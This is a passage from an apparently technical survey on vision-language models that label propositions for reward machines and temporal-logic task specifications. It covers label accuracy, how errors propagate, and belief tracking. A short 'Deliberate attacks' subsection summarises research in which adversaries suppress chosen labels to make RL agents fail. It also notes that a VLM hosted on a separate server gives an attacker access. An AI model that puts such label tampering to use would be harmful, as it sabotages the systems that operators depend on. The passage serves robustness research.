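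As with the green lights earlier, precision depends on how common the proposition is, so comparing precision between propositions is risky. The model's false-positive rates for "on a circle" and "on a triangle" are similar, at about 0.6% and 0.4%, but its precision is 88.5% for circles and 96.7% for triangles. Precision is lower for circles mainly because the agent spends far less time on them. If it had been on circles as often as on triangles, the same error rates would have given a precision of about 96%.

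Pickups are even rarer, so always answering "no" would be 99.0% accurate. The model's accuracy rounds to 100.0%, but its recall of 97.0% is more informative. Episodes in this dataset average about 146 steps and between three and four pickups, so the model misses a pickup in roughly one episode in ten. These figures presumably include the correction that moves each answer to the nearest pickup action. Without it, an answer one frame late would count as both a miss and a false alarm.

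The same imbalance affects hand checks of a labelling function. A random sample of 1,000 frames would contain about ten pickups of a red object, so a single extra miss would change the measured recall by ten percentage points. It is better to search for true cases and measure recall on those, then use a random sample to measure the false-positive rate.

### The drawer and the window

The model's accuracy is 59.0% for the window, lower than the 63.9% it would get by always answering "no". For the drawer, its accuracy is 74.6%, compared with 68.1% for always answering "no". The counts per 1,000 frames show that the model makes different kinds of errors on the two propositions.

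| Proposition | Correct "yes" | False "yes" | Missed | Correct "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube is in the drawer | 167 | 4 | 3 | 826 |
| Drawer is open | 287 | 223 | 32 | 458 |
| Window is fully open | 145 | 194 | 216 | 445 |

The model correctly labels nine out of ten open drawers but also labels a third of the others as open. It seems to apply a loose standard. The scene description in the prompt defines an open drawer by a displaced panel and a visible gap. If the simulator counts a drawer as open only beyond a certain distance, the model would label some slightly open drawers as open when the simulator does not. Some of the errors would then come from different definitions of "open", and a more exact question might remove them, but nobody has tested this.

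The model misses 60% of the fully open windows and labels 30% of the others as fully open. A loose standard cannot explain both errors, because loosening or tightening a standard reduces one kind of error but increases the other. The window is fully open in 43% of the frames where the model answers "yes" and in 33% of those where it answers "no", so the answer carries very little information. The balanced accuracy is 55%, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing.

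The model may be consistently misreading the position of the window's handle, even though the prompt describes where the handle should be and includes one example frame of each kind. A small network that Parac, Ardon and colleagues trained on the labels did no better on the window, which suggests that the errors are not random noise. Interpolation between every tenth frame is also unlikely to be the main cause, since the cube's labels were interpolated the same way and were 99.3% accurate.

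### Accuracy across many models

Gemma 4 31B's trouble with the window could be specific to that model. In ViPlan, Merler and colleagues screened 21 open models with between 5.6 and 78 billion parameters, and ran GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 Nano and GPT-5.2 for reference. One test environment is a blocks world with three to six coloured blocks in four or five columns. The other is a simulated household where a robot does chores such as sorting books or cleaning out drawers. Each environment has 75 tasks, 25 at each of three levels of difficulty. Every open model attempted all the tasks twice, once labelling propositions for a symbolic planner and once choosing the actions itself. The five models with the best combined score, InternVL3.5 38B, InternVL3 78B, Qwen3-VL 32B, Qwen2.5-VL 72B and Gemma 3 27B, then went through further variants.

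The blocks world has five kinds of proposition: a column is to the left of another, a column is to the right of another, a block is in a column, a block is on another block, and a block is "clear". For the last, the model is asked whether the block is the topmost in its column. The accuracies on the hard tasks are below, with the share of those tasks that the planner solved using the model's labels.

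| Model | Left of | Right of | In column | On | Topmost | All questions | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5 38B | 100% | 100% | 99% | 95% | 100% | 98% | 60% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 97% | 98% | 95% | 98% | 36% |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98% | 81% | 98% | 8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 97% | 100% | 94% | 90% | 69% | 93% | 0% |
| InternVL3 8B | 99–100% | 99–100% | 97% | 88% | 58% | 92% | 0% |
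| DeepSeek-VL2 | 88% | 100% | 98% | 82% | 54% | 88% | 0% |

The top three models have the same overall accuracy, yet one solves 15 of the 25 tasks, one solves nine and one solves two. The kinds of questions they get wrong probably explain much of the difference between the two InternVL3.5 models. With six blocks and four columns, a full description of the scene takes 84 questions (leaving out those that relate an object to itself). At these rates, each model gets about 1.7 of them wrong on average. Nearly all of the larger model's errors concern which block is on which. About two thirds of the smaller model's errors concern which blocks are topmost, and the planner may move only topmost blocks.

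The overall accuracy is also misleadingly high for every model. Of the 84 questions, 24 are about left and right. Most models answer these perfectly, and the planner never uses the answers. Always answering "no" would get 80% of the remaining 60 right, since each block is in only one column and on at most one other block.

"Topmost" is the hardest of the five because it depends on everything above the block, and accuracy falls as blocks are added. Merler and colleagues point out that it follows logically from "on", because a block is topmost if no other block is on it. A program could therefore compute "topmost" from the model's answers about "on". With six blocks, this takes five correct answers for each block. If errors were independent, this method would raise the smaller InternVL3.5 model's accuracy from 81% to about 90% but lower the larger one's from 100% to about 77%.

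#### Models that favour one answer

Some models favour one answer whatever the image shows. Merler and colleagues found that Molmo and the AyaVision models are strongly biased towards "yes", while DeepSeek-VL2 tends to answer "no". They measured accuracy separately on true and false cases but left those figures out of the paper.

DeepSeek-VL2's results on "topmost" fit this description. It scored lowest on the simple tasks, at 23%, compared with 33% on the medium tasks and 54% on the hard ones. A simple task spreads three blocks over four columns, so most blocks are topmost and "no" is usually wrong. Its accuracy over all questions on the simple tasks was still 91%, because "no" is the right answer to most of the other questions. A designer could catch a bias like this by testing the model on a few frames where the proposition is known to be true and a few where it is known to be false.

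#### The household

Labels were much less accurate in the household than in the blocks world. Over all questions on the hard tasks, the five selected models scored between 46% and 78%. InternVL3.5 38B, the best labeller in the blocks world, had the lowest score. According to Merler and colleagues, even the strongest models scored below 90% on questions about whether one object is next to another, whether a container is open and whether an object is within the robot's reach. They scored higher on questions about whether the robot is holding something and whether an object is inside a container.

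Hidden objects alone can't explain this, because the VLM answered only questions about what was visible from the robot's viewpoint. For the other questions, the simulator supplied the value, or the system kept the previous value if the current action did not affect it.

These scores are a poor way to rank the models, because each model's answers influence what the robot does next and therefore which questions come up. If a model wrongly answers that an action is possible, the robot may attempt it repeatedly, and the same error may be counted each time. Mistral-Small-3.1 24B had one of the highest accuracies on the hard household tasks (83%) but solved none of them.

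Merler and colleagues found little difference overall between two closed models, GPT-4.1 and the newer GPT-5.2, although GPT-5.2 labelled the hard household tasks more accurately (82% against 70%). GPT-5.2 dates from December 2025, so current models may well do better, particularly on questions that need only better visual perception.

### Step-by-step reasoning

ViPlan found that asking models to explain what they see before each answer had no consistent effect. For the five selected models, it changed the share of tasks solved from 47% to 44% in the blocks world and from 4% to 6% in the household. Truncation does not explain this result, because the explanations were typically 100 to 115 tokens long and none reached the length limit.

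The averages conceal large changes in both directions. On the hard household tasks, explanations raised InternVL3.5 38B's accuracy from 46% to 69% and lowered Gemma 3 27B's from 75% to 66%, so the choice to use them needs testing for each model. Reading some of the explanations also helps, because sensible reasoning can start from a misreading. In one household example, the model concluded that an open window was closed because it saw the panes as aligned with the frame, with no visible gap.

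### Labelling propositions or choosing actions

In ViPlan, models solved a larger share of tasks in the blocks world when they labelled propositions for a planner than when they chose actions directly. The reverse was true in the household. Both results held at every level of difficulty, averaged over the five models and the variants of each method.

| Role of the VLM | Blocks: simple | Medium | Hard | All | Household: simple | Medium | Hard | All |
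|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels propositions | 67% | 47% | 24% | 46% | 11% | 1% | 3% | 5% |
| Chooses actions | 22% | 6% | 1% | 9% | 58% | 27% | 18% | 34% |

The test with blank images helps to explain the reversal. When InternVL3.5 38B chose the actions, it solved as many household tasks in total with blank images as with real ones. With blank images it solved more of the simple tasks (16 instead of 11) but none of the hard ones (instead of five). When the same model labelled propositions, blank images lowered its score from 83% to zero in the blocks world and from 4% to zero in the household.

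In the household, the model that chose actions often succeeded without relying on the images. Its prompt contained the goal, the rules for each action, a record of previous actions and a description of objects out of view. With that information, general knowledge about drawers and books helps a lot, but it doesn't help with blocks in random columns. The model that labelled propositions had to get the visual facts right in both settings, and in the household it could not do so reliably. At 75% accuracy, ten independent answers would all be correct only 6% of the time, and Merler and colleagues note that an episode can require up to 120 answers.

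A wrong answer is also hard to recover from. If the model wrongly reports that a condition for an action is not met, the planner may not find a plan that reaches the goal. If it wrongly reports that the condition is met, the robot attempts an impossible action and may keep repeating it. Actions that fail by chance seem to cause fewer problems. When each action in the blocks world had a 10% chance of failing, the planner still solved 100%, 88% and 68% of the simple, medium and hard tasks using labels from InternVL3.5 38B.

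The comparison shows that label accuracy has to be very high before the logic is of any use. It doesn't show that logical specifications are a bad idea in households, because a VLM that succeeds by guessing a plausible plan from text would be a poor monitor. A monitor has to notice when events depart from what is plausible. The comparison also shows why accuracy alone is an incomplete measure. Merler and colleagues criticize S3E, the system that asks about every combination of predicate and objects, on this point. Its evaluation did not cover how well a planner performs with the estimated states, which is hard to predict from the accuracy of the labels.

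### Evidence from real robots

SkillWrapper used GPT-5 to label propositions from camera images outside a simulator. Some of the test tasks were impossible, and Yang and colleagues counted these as correct if the planner returned no plan. These tasks test the labels indirectly, because the system plans from a labelled start to a labelled goal, and a wrong label at either end can make an impossible task look feasible.

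In the simulated kitchen, both versions recognised every impossible task. On a real Franka arm, the version with an expert's propositions and action descriptions recognised seven out of 15 attempts (46.7%), and the version that had invented its own propositions recognised 66.7%. Wrong labels are a likely reason for the drop, but an expert's list that lacks some distinction would have the same effect, and 15 attempts is a small sample.

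SkillWrapper has some protection against mislabelling while it is learning. It scores each candidate proposition on all the recorded successes and failures of the robot's skills and keeps it only if the score is high enough, so it tends to discard propositions that GPT-5 labels erratically. Someone who writes a specification can't discard "the window is open" if the user cares about the window.

### What makes a proposition easy or hard

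Colour and presence are the easiest things to label. In the manipulation scene, a lock shows its state by turning red or white, and the model is right at least 97% of the time. The cube is bright red, and the prompt says that a cube that isn't visible must be in the drawer, so the model mostly has to check whether a red cube is visible elsewhere. Detecting a pickup also means checking whether an object is still there, although the model has to compare frames. Low contrast can cause errors even with these labels, as when SkillWrapper's robot may have failed to distinguish a sponge from its background.

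Judging how far something is open is much harder. This was the weak point in both simulators, even though the models and the wording of the questions differed. The visible evidence may be a shift of a few pixels in a handle or a panel, and the two answers have no natural boundary between them.

Most models were perfect on left and right, and good on which block is in which column, because these spatial relations are sharply defined and the blocks are easy to tell apart. "Next to" is vaguer. The simulator applies some rule about distance, and the model has to estimate the cutoff. More capable models may not close this gap, because part of the disagreement between the model's labels and the simulator's is about what "next to" means.

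Reachability depends on the length of the robot's arm and on conventions that no image shows. In ViPlan's description of the household, moving to an object makes every other object unreachable, except the contents of an open container. A book lying beside the target would therefore count as out of reach, though a VLM could reasonably label it reachable from the image.

A designer can sometimes replace a hard question with an easier one. To detect whether a drawer is open, one could stick bright tape along the inside, where it shows only once the drawer has moved a chosen distance, and ask the model whether the tape is visible. The model would then look for a colour instead of judging a position, and the placement of the tape would define "open". Because the gripper could still cover the tape, a "no" would need more care than a "yes".

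## How a wrong label changes the specified task

In the drawer task, a false positive from the VLM for "the window is open" ends the episode without reward. A false positive for "the drawer is open" moves the machine to its second stage. A false positive for "the cube is in the drawer" has no effect at u₀ but gives the agent the full reward at u₁. Accuracy figures count these errors the same way, but their effects depend on the proposition's place in the formula and on how far the task has progressed.

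### One error in each kind of formula

The table shows what a single wrong label can do. "For good" means that no later label can change the result.

| Formula | Wrong label for | One false positive | One false negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| F p ("eventually p") | p | True for good, even if p never happens | No effect if another step has the label p; otherwise the goal counts as missed |
| G ¬p ("always not p") | p | False for good | A violation goes unrecorded, unless another step has the label p |
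| p U q ("p until q") | p | Hides a step at which p failed | False for good, if q has not happened yet |
| | q | True for good, so p no longer has to hold | p has to hold for longer, and the formula is false if p fails first or q does not recur |
| F(p ∧ X F q) ("p, then q") | p | A q that comes before the real p now counts | The second stage starts late, and any q before then does not count |
| | q | Completes the task if p has already happened; otherwise no effect | The same as for "eventually q" |

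Any formula can be rewritten so that each ¬ stands directly in front of a proposition. A false positive for a proposition without a ¬ can then make the formula wrongly true but never wrongly false. A false positive for a proposition with a ¬ can only make it wrongly false. False negatives have the opposite effects. A designer should therefore worry most about false positives for "open the drawer" and false negatives for "never open the window", because these can make the formula wrongly true.

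"Until" is easy to misjudge because it requires its first condition to hold at every step until the second becomes true. Take the instruction "hold the cube until it is above the drawer". If the VLM misses "the gripper is holding the cube" in one frame before the cube is above the drawer, the formula becomes false, although the same miss would hardly matter in "eventually hold the cube". The designer could instead write "the cube is not on the table until it is above the drawer", starting once the robot has lifted the cube. This formula becomes false if the VLM wrongly reports the cube on the table in one of those frames. The two formulas differ slightly in meaning, since a cube dropped on the floor violates only the first. The second may still be the better choice if the VLM rarely reports a cube on an empty table.

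### Errors that repair themselves

If the VLM misses a lasting condition, the machine is usually only delayed, because the VLM can still detect the condition in the next frame. A missed pickup is never recorded, because the event is over by the next frame.

False entry into a terminal state is also permanent, because the episode ends and no later label can correct the mistake. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, define two such states, an accepting state for successful completion and a rejecting state for unrecoverable failure.

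When a false label moves the machine into an ordinary state, that state can become correct if the real event follows. Suppose a false "the drawer is open" moves the machine to u₁ at step 10, and the robot opens the drawer at step 20. The machine state is correct from step 20 on. But the robot may never open the drawer, because its policy depends on the machine state, and at u₁ the policy is to deliver the cube.

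*Adversarial Attacks to Reward Machine-based Reinforcement Learning* (Nodari, 2023) describes this problem in a simple corridor. The agent has to walk right to a button, press it to make a cookie appear, and then walk left to the cookie. If a false label moves the reward machine to "cookie available" too early, the agent keeps walking left towards a cookie that does not exist. Missing a real button press is less serious if the agent can go back and press the button again. Whether the agent can recover from an error therefore depends on the environment and the policy as well as the formula.

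### How errors accumulate

Let f be the false-positive rate and r the recall, and assume for now that errors are independent. If p never holds, each label is correct with probability 1 − f, so all n labels are correct with probability (1 − f)^n. The other formulas in the table follow in the same way.

| What happens | Probability | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Eventually p" becomes true within n steps, although p never holds | 1 − (1 − f)^n | f = 1%, n = 100 | 63% |
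| "Always not p" becomes false within n steps, although p never holds | 1 − (1 − f)^n | f = 1%, n = 100 | 63% |
| The VLM misses all m steps of a violation | (1 − r)^m | r = 0.97, m = 2 | 0.09% |
| The VLM detects all k momentary events in a sequence | r^k | r = 0.97, k = 6 | 83% |
| The VLM labels p as true at all n steps before q | r^n | r = 0.97, n = 50 | 22% |

The recall of 0.97 is RM-VLM's figure for pickups, and one of its tasks is to pick up all six objects in the room. At this recall, an agent that picks up all six still has at least one pickup missing from its record in about one episode in six. Detecting all six pickups in 95% of episodes would require a recall of 0.991. Reducing the 63% in the first row to below 5% would require a false-positive rate of about 0.05%, or one false alarm in 2,000 labels.

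Good detectors can fall short of this. The figures for "the agent is on a red object" in GeoGrid imply a false-positive rate of about 0.37%. Episodes in that dataset average 47 steps, so the detector would have a 16% chance of recording a visit even if the agent never went near a red object.

For formulas with several propositions, the error rates can be combined in a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) does this for a car that must stop beside a pedestrian. It starts from a confusion matrix, which gives the probability of each label for each true class of object. The car's controller chooses its next state based on the label, so the probability of moving from one state to another is the sum of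 the probabilities of all labels that cause that move. A model checker then computes the probability that the car satisfies the formula.

In an example from Badithela and colleagues, a car must stop just before the pedestrian's position if there is a pedestrian, must not stop there otherwise, and must not stop anywhere earlier. A missed pedestrian violates the first rule, and a false alarm can violate one of the others. Badithela and colleagues point out that designers of safety-critical systems usually maximise recall, which does not always give the best chance of satisfying the whole specification.

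The same construction applies to the reward machine in the drawer task. Suppose the robot stands still for 100 steps with the drawer and window shut and the cube on the table, and each of the three propositions has a false-positive rate of 1%. At each step from u₀, the machine moves to the rejecting state with probability 0.01, moves to u₁ with probability 0.01 × 0.99, and otherwise stays at u₀. At each step from u₁, it moves to the rejecting state with probability 0.01, moves to the accepting state with probability 0.01 × 0.99, and otherwise stays at u₁.

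| Machine state after 100 steps | Probability |
|---|---|
| u₀, the correct state | 13% |
| u₁ | 14% |
| Accepted, with a reward of 1 | 15% |
| Rejected | 58% |

The labels for each proposition are 99% accurate, yet the machine is in the correct state only 13% of the time. In 15% of episodes, the robot also earns the full reward without moving.

All these figures depend on errors being independent, but Li and colleagues warn that errors from repeated queries to the same model are correlated. If a reflection made the window look open throughout one episode in a hundred, and there were no other false positives, the false-positive rate would still be 1%, but only 1% of episodes would end wrongly, instead of 63%. A designer should therefore also measure the share of episodes with at least one false positive, which requires no assumption about independence.

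### A controlled test with random errors

Parac, Ardon and colleagues tested the effect of independent errors by taking the true labels of two GeoGrid tasks and flipping the value of each proposition at each step with a fixed probability. In the ordering task, the agent has to visit all six objects, red before blue and blue before green. In the safety task, it has to visit a red, a blue and a green object in that order while avoiding triangles. The table shows how often the flips led to a wrong machine state when the machine treated every label as correct.

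| Probability of flipping each label | Ordering task: episodes with a wrong machine state | Safety task: episodes with a wrong machine state |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 15% | 11% |
| 2% | 46% | 37% |
| 5% | 75% | 64% |

Labels that were 98% accurate thus put the machine in a wrong state in nearly half of the ordering episodes. The flips also reduced the agents' success, and the size of the drop depended on how the agents tracked the machine state.

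The results fit the formula 1 − (1 − ε)^m fairly well, where ε is the flip probability and m is the number of labels in an episode for which a flip matters. The formula gives 14%, 45% and 79% for the ordering task with m = 30, and 10%, 36% and 68% for the safety task with m = 22. It overestimates the damage at the highest noise level in both tasks, as expected if m varies between episodes.

An episode of 47 steps has 235 labels, so if the test episodes were about as long as those in the dataset, most flips had no effect. The safety instruction doesn't mention circles, for example, so a wrong label for "the agent is on a circle" need not affect the machine. Before running any experiment, a designer can go through the machine state by state and count the propositions for which one wrong label would cause a wrong move.

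About 0.4% of Gemma's labels in GeoGrid are wrong, which is close to the lowest noise level in the test. If these errors were as scattered as the flips, they would corrupt about one ordering episode in nine. This estimate is rough because a VLM's errors probably cluster, and most of Gemma's errors in GeoGrid are false positives.

### Sensitivity to noise in other environments

Noise at the same error rate can have very different effects on different tasks. In *Assessing the Robustness of Intelligence-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, Nodari and Cerutti (2023) trained ten agents in each of two small worlds, using correct labels and hand-written reward machines. In CookieWorld, pressing a button in one room makes a cookie appear in one of two other rooms, and the agent must find and eat it. In SymbolWorld, a symbol and sometimes an arrow in the first room indicate which symbol the agent must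 reach and where. An agent sees only the room it is in.

All the agents succeeded in every episode when the labels were correct. Nodari and Cerutti then altered a given share of the labels by deleting one event or replacing it with a random one. With 30% of labels altered, the agents' success rate fell to 61% in CookieWorld but only to 97% in SymbolWorld.

The reward machine in SymbolWorld records the target when the agent first sees the instruction. One wrong label at that moment can send the agent to the wrong symbol, even if all later labels are correct. Most later errors do no harm. Every failure in SymbolWorld ended with the agent at a wrong symbol. An average success rate of 97% therefore hides a serious weakness, especially if a detector's errors are concentrated on the frame where the agent first sees the instruction.

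Nodari also compared this noise, which can introduce false events, with a version that only deletes true ones. The figures below are failure rates for agents that received extra rewards for progress during training. They also cover a third environment, Keys World, which was the hardest to learn.

| Environment | Labels altered | Failures when events are deleted or replaced | Failures when events are only deleted |
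|---|---|---|---|
| Cookie World | 10% | 15% | 2% |
| | 50% | 51% | 12% |
| Keys World | 10% | 17% | 10% |
| | 50% | 79% | 64% |
| Symbol World | 10% | 1% | 0% |
| | 50% | 7% | 0% |

Each alteration in the last column deletes at least one true event, while those in the third column delete at most one. The additional failures in the third column must therefore come from false events. False positives are more harmful than misses in these environments, but the difference varies a lot. An agent in Cookie World can often make up for a miss by repeating the action, which seems harder in Keys World.

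#### Deliberate attacks

An attacker who chooses which labels to suppress can do more damage than random noise. In Cookie World, Nodari suppressed the label that records the button press. All of the agents failed when it was suppressed every time, but none failed when it was suppressed only the first time, because each one could move away and press the button again.

In Keys World, suppressing one transition at its first occurrence affected less than 0.2% of the labels but made an agent fail in 66% of episodes. That result comes from a single agent, the only one that had learned the task well without the extra rewards. Agents trained with those rewards failed in about 4% of episodes under a similar attack. The 66% is therefore poor evidence of how vulnerable such agents usually are, but it shows that the number of wrong labels can be a very poor predictor of the damage.

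These attacks require access to the connection between the labelling function and the agent. Nodari notes that a labelling function for images may run on a separate server, which gives an attacker a chance to gain that access. A robot that sends its camera images to a hosted VLM has this arrangement.

### The intended and the effective specification

Let L be the true labelling function, L̂ the detector's approximation and φ the designer's formula. For an episode with environment states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ, the two specifications are:

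- Intended: L(s₀), L(s₁), …, L(sₙ) satisfies φ.
- Effective: L̂(s₀), L̂(s₁), …, L̂(sₙ) satisfies φ.

The agent is given the designer's formula evaluated on the detector's labels, so a proof that the agent satisfies it does not establish that the formula holds for the actual events. If a model checker proves that a controller satisfies G ¬w on those labels, the detector will never report an open window, but the window may still be open. Badithela and colleagues make the same point about controllers proven correct, because the proofs assume perfect perception.

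The proof does carry over if the detector makes errors only in the safe direction. By the rule about negation, the drawer formula requires a detector with no false positives for d and c and no false negatives for w. Every episode that satisfies the formula on the detector's labels then also satisfies it on the true labels. No VLM meets this condition, but the condition identifies which error rate matters for each proposition. A guarantee such as the earlier bound of 0.975^N only needs to count errors in the unsafe direction. But a detector that always reports an open window would have no false negatives for w, so the designer also has to check that the robot can still complete the task.

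#### Random and systematic errors

Random errors make the effective task inconsistent. The same behaviour earns a reward in one episode and nothing in the next, depending on image details irrelevant to the task. Systematic errors replace the intended task with a different but consistent one. If a detector counts every half-open window as open, "open the window" effectively means "open the window at least halfway", and "never open the window" means "always keep it less than half open".

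The mining task that Li and colleagues use as a running example shows the same effect. A robot has to dig up gold and bring it to a depot, but one cell contains iron pyrite, which its detector gives a 60% probability of being gold. With a threshold of 50%, the detector labels this cell as gold every time. A reward machine that uses these labels would reward the robot for delivering pyrite, and an agent trained on that reward could learn to prefer the pyrite cell if it is closer, since it gets the same reward for either mineral.

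Varying the condition itself is a better test for systematic error than asking the VLM again, which gives the same wrong answer. One could photograph the window in ten positions from shut to fully open, with the robot arm and the lighting different each time. If the VLM's answer always changes at the same position, its answers follow a consistent definition of "open", and the designer can write that definition into the specification or change the question. If the answers are mixed at every position, as RM-VLM's poor results for the window might suggest, no simple redefinition will help.

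#### Correct labels for the wrong proposition

The effective task can also differ from the intended one when every label is correct. Parac and colleagues state that the labels must preserve enough information from the history to determine the reward and when the episode ends. A proposition that is too coarse violates this condition. Suppose a table has a red and a blue cube on it, the user wants the red one in the drawer, and the only available proposition is "a cube is in the drawer". Putting either cube in the drawer produces the same sequence of labels, so every reward machine must give both episodes the same reward. The designer needs a proposition that distinguishes the cubes, because a more accurate VLM would still produce the same labels.

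A designer can look for such gaps by imagining an episode that the user would reject and writing down its labels. If a successful episode could have the same labels, the set of propositions is too coarse. For "put the cube in the drawer", the labels could be the same if the robot threw the cube in, or if a person put it there while the robot watched. The designer then has to decide whether either matters.

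Bad wording causes the same kind of failure. The question that lets a nine-tenths-open window pass the ban is an example. Accuracy tests will not reveal the problem if the simulator uses the same definition, because the label will be scored as correct.

The reverse can happen too. If some of RM-VLM's false positives for the drawer come from narrow gaps that the simulator doesn't count as open, a user who wanted the drawer to stay shut would agree with the VLM's labels.

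Some systems also learn the reward machine from labelled episodes. Parac and colleagues point out that wrong labels then lead to wrong machines. The designer therefore has to check the learned machine against the intended task, as well as the labels against the scene.

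## Tracking progress through the task when labels are uncertain

If a VLM fails to detect that the drawer has opened, the reward machine stays at u₀, and from then on the robot's policy acts on the wrong machine state. One remedy is to keep a belief over machine states, such as 70% for u₀ and 30% for u₁. RoVLaP and PRaVaSS keep similar beliefs about facts in the scene. A belief over machine states also has to combine the evidence from a whole episode, and the obvious way to do this can give badly wrong results.

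Li and colleagues treat the task as a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the agent receives observations but never sees the machine state. They prove that the choice of labelling function doesn't affect the best possible behaviour, because the agent could work out anything in the labels from its own observations. In principle, an agent could do without labels. But in their experiments, agents that learned from the history alone made little progress in any of four environments, so a good summary of the history is valuable in practice.

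### Three ways to update the machine state

The simplest tracker trusts each label. If L̂_t is the estimated label at step t, the estimated machine state is

û_t = δ_u(û_{t−1}, L̂_t)

This method uses the reward machine's ordinary transition, with the estimated label in place of the true one. A wrong label can affect every later state, and probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 have the same effect if both pass the cut-off. A cut-off that is too high can also prevent learning. Parac and colleagues gave an agent detectors whose positive reports meant an 80% probability that the event had happened. The agent learned its task well with a cut-off of 0.7, but with a cut-off of 0.9 the program rejected every positive report, so the agent could not learn a reward machine.

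The independent tracker spreads probability over the machine states. Let b_t(u) be the belief in machine state u after step t, and q_t(ℓ) the probability that the true label at step t is ℓ. Then

b_t(u′) = Σ_u Σ_ℓ b_{t−1}(u) · q_t(ℓ) · 1[δ_u(u, ℓ) = u′]

The last factor is 1 if label ℓ takes the machine from u to u′, and 0 otherwise. The sum therefore adds up the probabilities of all the ways to reach u′. Suppose the drawer is slightly open, so the VLM gives "the drawer is open" a probability of only 0.4 in each frame. The cube drops into the drawer in the third frame, and the window is certainly shut.

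| Frame | P(d) | P(c) | Trusting tracker | Belief in u₀ | Belief in u₁ | Belief in "accepted" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0 | u₀ | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0 | u₀ | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.9 | u₀ | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.58 |

The trusting tracker never leaves u₀, so it misses a completed task. The independent tracker assigns acceptance a probability of 58%. But the rise from 0.40 to 0.64 in the second frame is suspicious, since the second image contains nothing new.

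A third method predicts the machine state from the whole history of observations o and actions a:

b_t = g(o₁, a₁, …, a_{t−1}, o_t)

Li and colleagues use a recurrent neural network for g and train it on episodes with known machine states. The network can learn which errors tend to repeat. However, it is specific to one reward machine, so a new task requires new training with true labels, and the training data may contain few examples of rare transitions. The need for true labels is a serious drawback for anyone who turned to a VLM because they had no labelled data.

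Li and colleagues ask whether each tracker would give the right probabilities if its input model were ideal. All three would if the observations revealed the full state of the environment, but only the history-based tracker is sure to when something is hidden. The trusting tracker fails because it cannot express a probability, and the independent tracker fails because it cannot move probability back to an earlier state. Suppose the gripper covers the drawer in the first frame, and the drawer is as likely to be open as shut. The independent tracker moves half of its belief to u₁. In the second frame the gripper has moved away, and the drawer is shut and must have been shut all along. All the belief should return to u₀, but no label can move it back because the machine has no transition from u₁ to u₀.

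### Repeated questions share their errors

The problem with repeated evidence is easy to calculate in the gold-mining task from the previous section. Li and colleagues give the robot's belief that a cell contains gold as 0.8 for each of the four cells in the right-hand column, which do contain gold, and as 0.6 and 0.3 for two nearer cells, which contain only iron pyrite.

If the robot digs once in the 0.3 cell, the independent tracker gives a probability of 0.3 that it has gold. After a second dig the probability is 0.51, and after k digs it is

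1 − 0.7^k

which comes to 0.83 for five digs and 0.97 for ten. The correct value is 0.3 throughout. Either every dig in that cell yields gold or none does, so the second dig has the same result as the first. The formula would be right for k different cells, each with its own independent 0.3 chance.

On a grid, the remedy is to update the belief only the first time the robot digs in a cell. Li, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL*, compared this rule with the other trackers as they gradually increased the errors in the robot's beliefs. The trusting tracker worked when errors were small but failed as soon as one pushed the belief about a cell over the 50% cut-off. The independent tracker performed poorly overall, usually because the robot kept digging in the same place. The first-dig rule performed much better. It has no obvious equivalent for camera images,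 because no two frames are identical and a program would have to decide which frames share an error.

The problem remains even with a very accurate detector. Parac and colleagues give an example in which an agent looks for a coffee machine on a grid of 108 cells, two of which contain one. The detector is right 99% of the time, whether or not a machine is present. Because coffee machines are so rare, the probability that the agent has found one is only 0.65 after one positive report. If the agent stays put and gets the same report twice more, the independent tracker raises this probability to 0.88 and then 0.96.

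They report that this had minimal practical impact in their experiments, so the error does not necessarily ruin a policy. However, they saw a related problem when all the relevant detectors were noisy. A little belief moved into the accepting state at each step, and some episodes ended too early because their program ended an episode once the terminal states held half of the belief. A reward machine that the agent had learned did better than the correct handwritten one because belief reached its accepting state more slowly.

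### What agents learned to do

Li and colleagues trained agents with each tracker in four environments. The labelling models were networks trained on labelled episodes, except in the mining task. That task used the fixed beliefs above, and the first-dig rule replaced the history-based network.

| Environment | Trusting tracker | Independent tracker | History-based tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold mining | Digs in the 0.6 cell and goes straight to the depot | Digs repeatedly in the same cells | Digs in several different cells |
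| Traffic light | Reverses through the junction, even on red | Waits for green | Waits for green |
| Kitchen | Enters and does the chores | Wanders around outside | Enters and does the chores |
| Colour matching | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |

In the traffic environment, the agent drives through a junction to fetch a package and then drives home. It has only a forward-facing camera, so it cannot see the light if it enters the junction in reverse. The light is red less than half the time, so the most likely label is always "no violation", and the trusting tracker records none. The independent tracker still assigns some probability to a violation, which was enough for the agent to learn to face the light and wait.

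The ranking reverses in the kitchen example. A cleaning robot starts in the foyer and has three chores, each already done with probability 1/3. It can't see which are done until it opens the kitchen door, which carries a small penalty. At every step outside, the independent tracker adds a new 1/3 chance that each chore is done, so after t steps its probability for a chore is 1 − (2/3)^t. After ten steps, it gives a probability of about 95% that all three are done, when the correct figure is 1/27, or about 4%, so the robot stays outside. The trusting tracker records every chore as not done, because 1/3 is below the cut-off. This is often wrong, but it sends the robot into the kitchen, where it can see which chores are done.

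These agents received the true rewards during training, including a penalty for running a red light, which was applied only when the agent got home. The reversing agent learned its habit despite this penalty. When the rewards also come from a VLM's labels, the agent may receive no penalty at all, because a violation that the VLM fails to label affects neither the tracker nor the reward.

An agent can sometimes make up for a poor tracker, as in the colour matching task, where a robot car has to touch the pillar of the colour named in its instructions. Only the history-based tracker was accurate on recorded random driving. The trusting and independent trackers gave uncertain estimates mostly when the car was near the distance that counts as touching, and a trained agent could reduce this uncertainty by driving closer.

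#### GPT-4o as the labelling function

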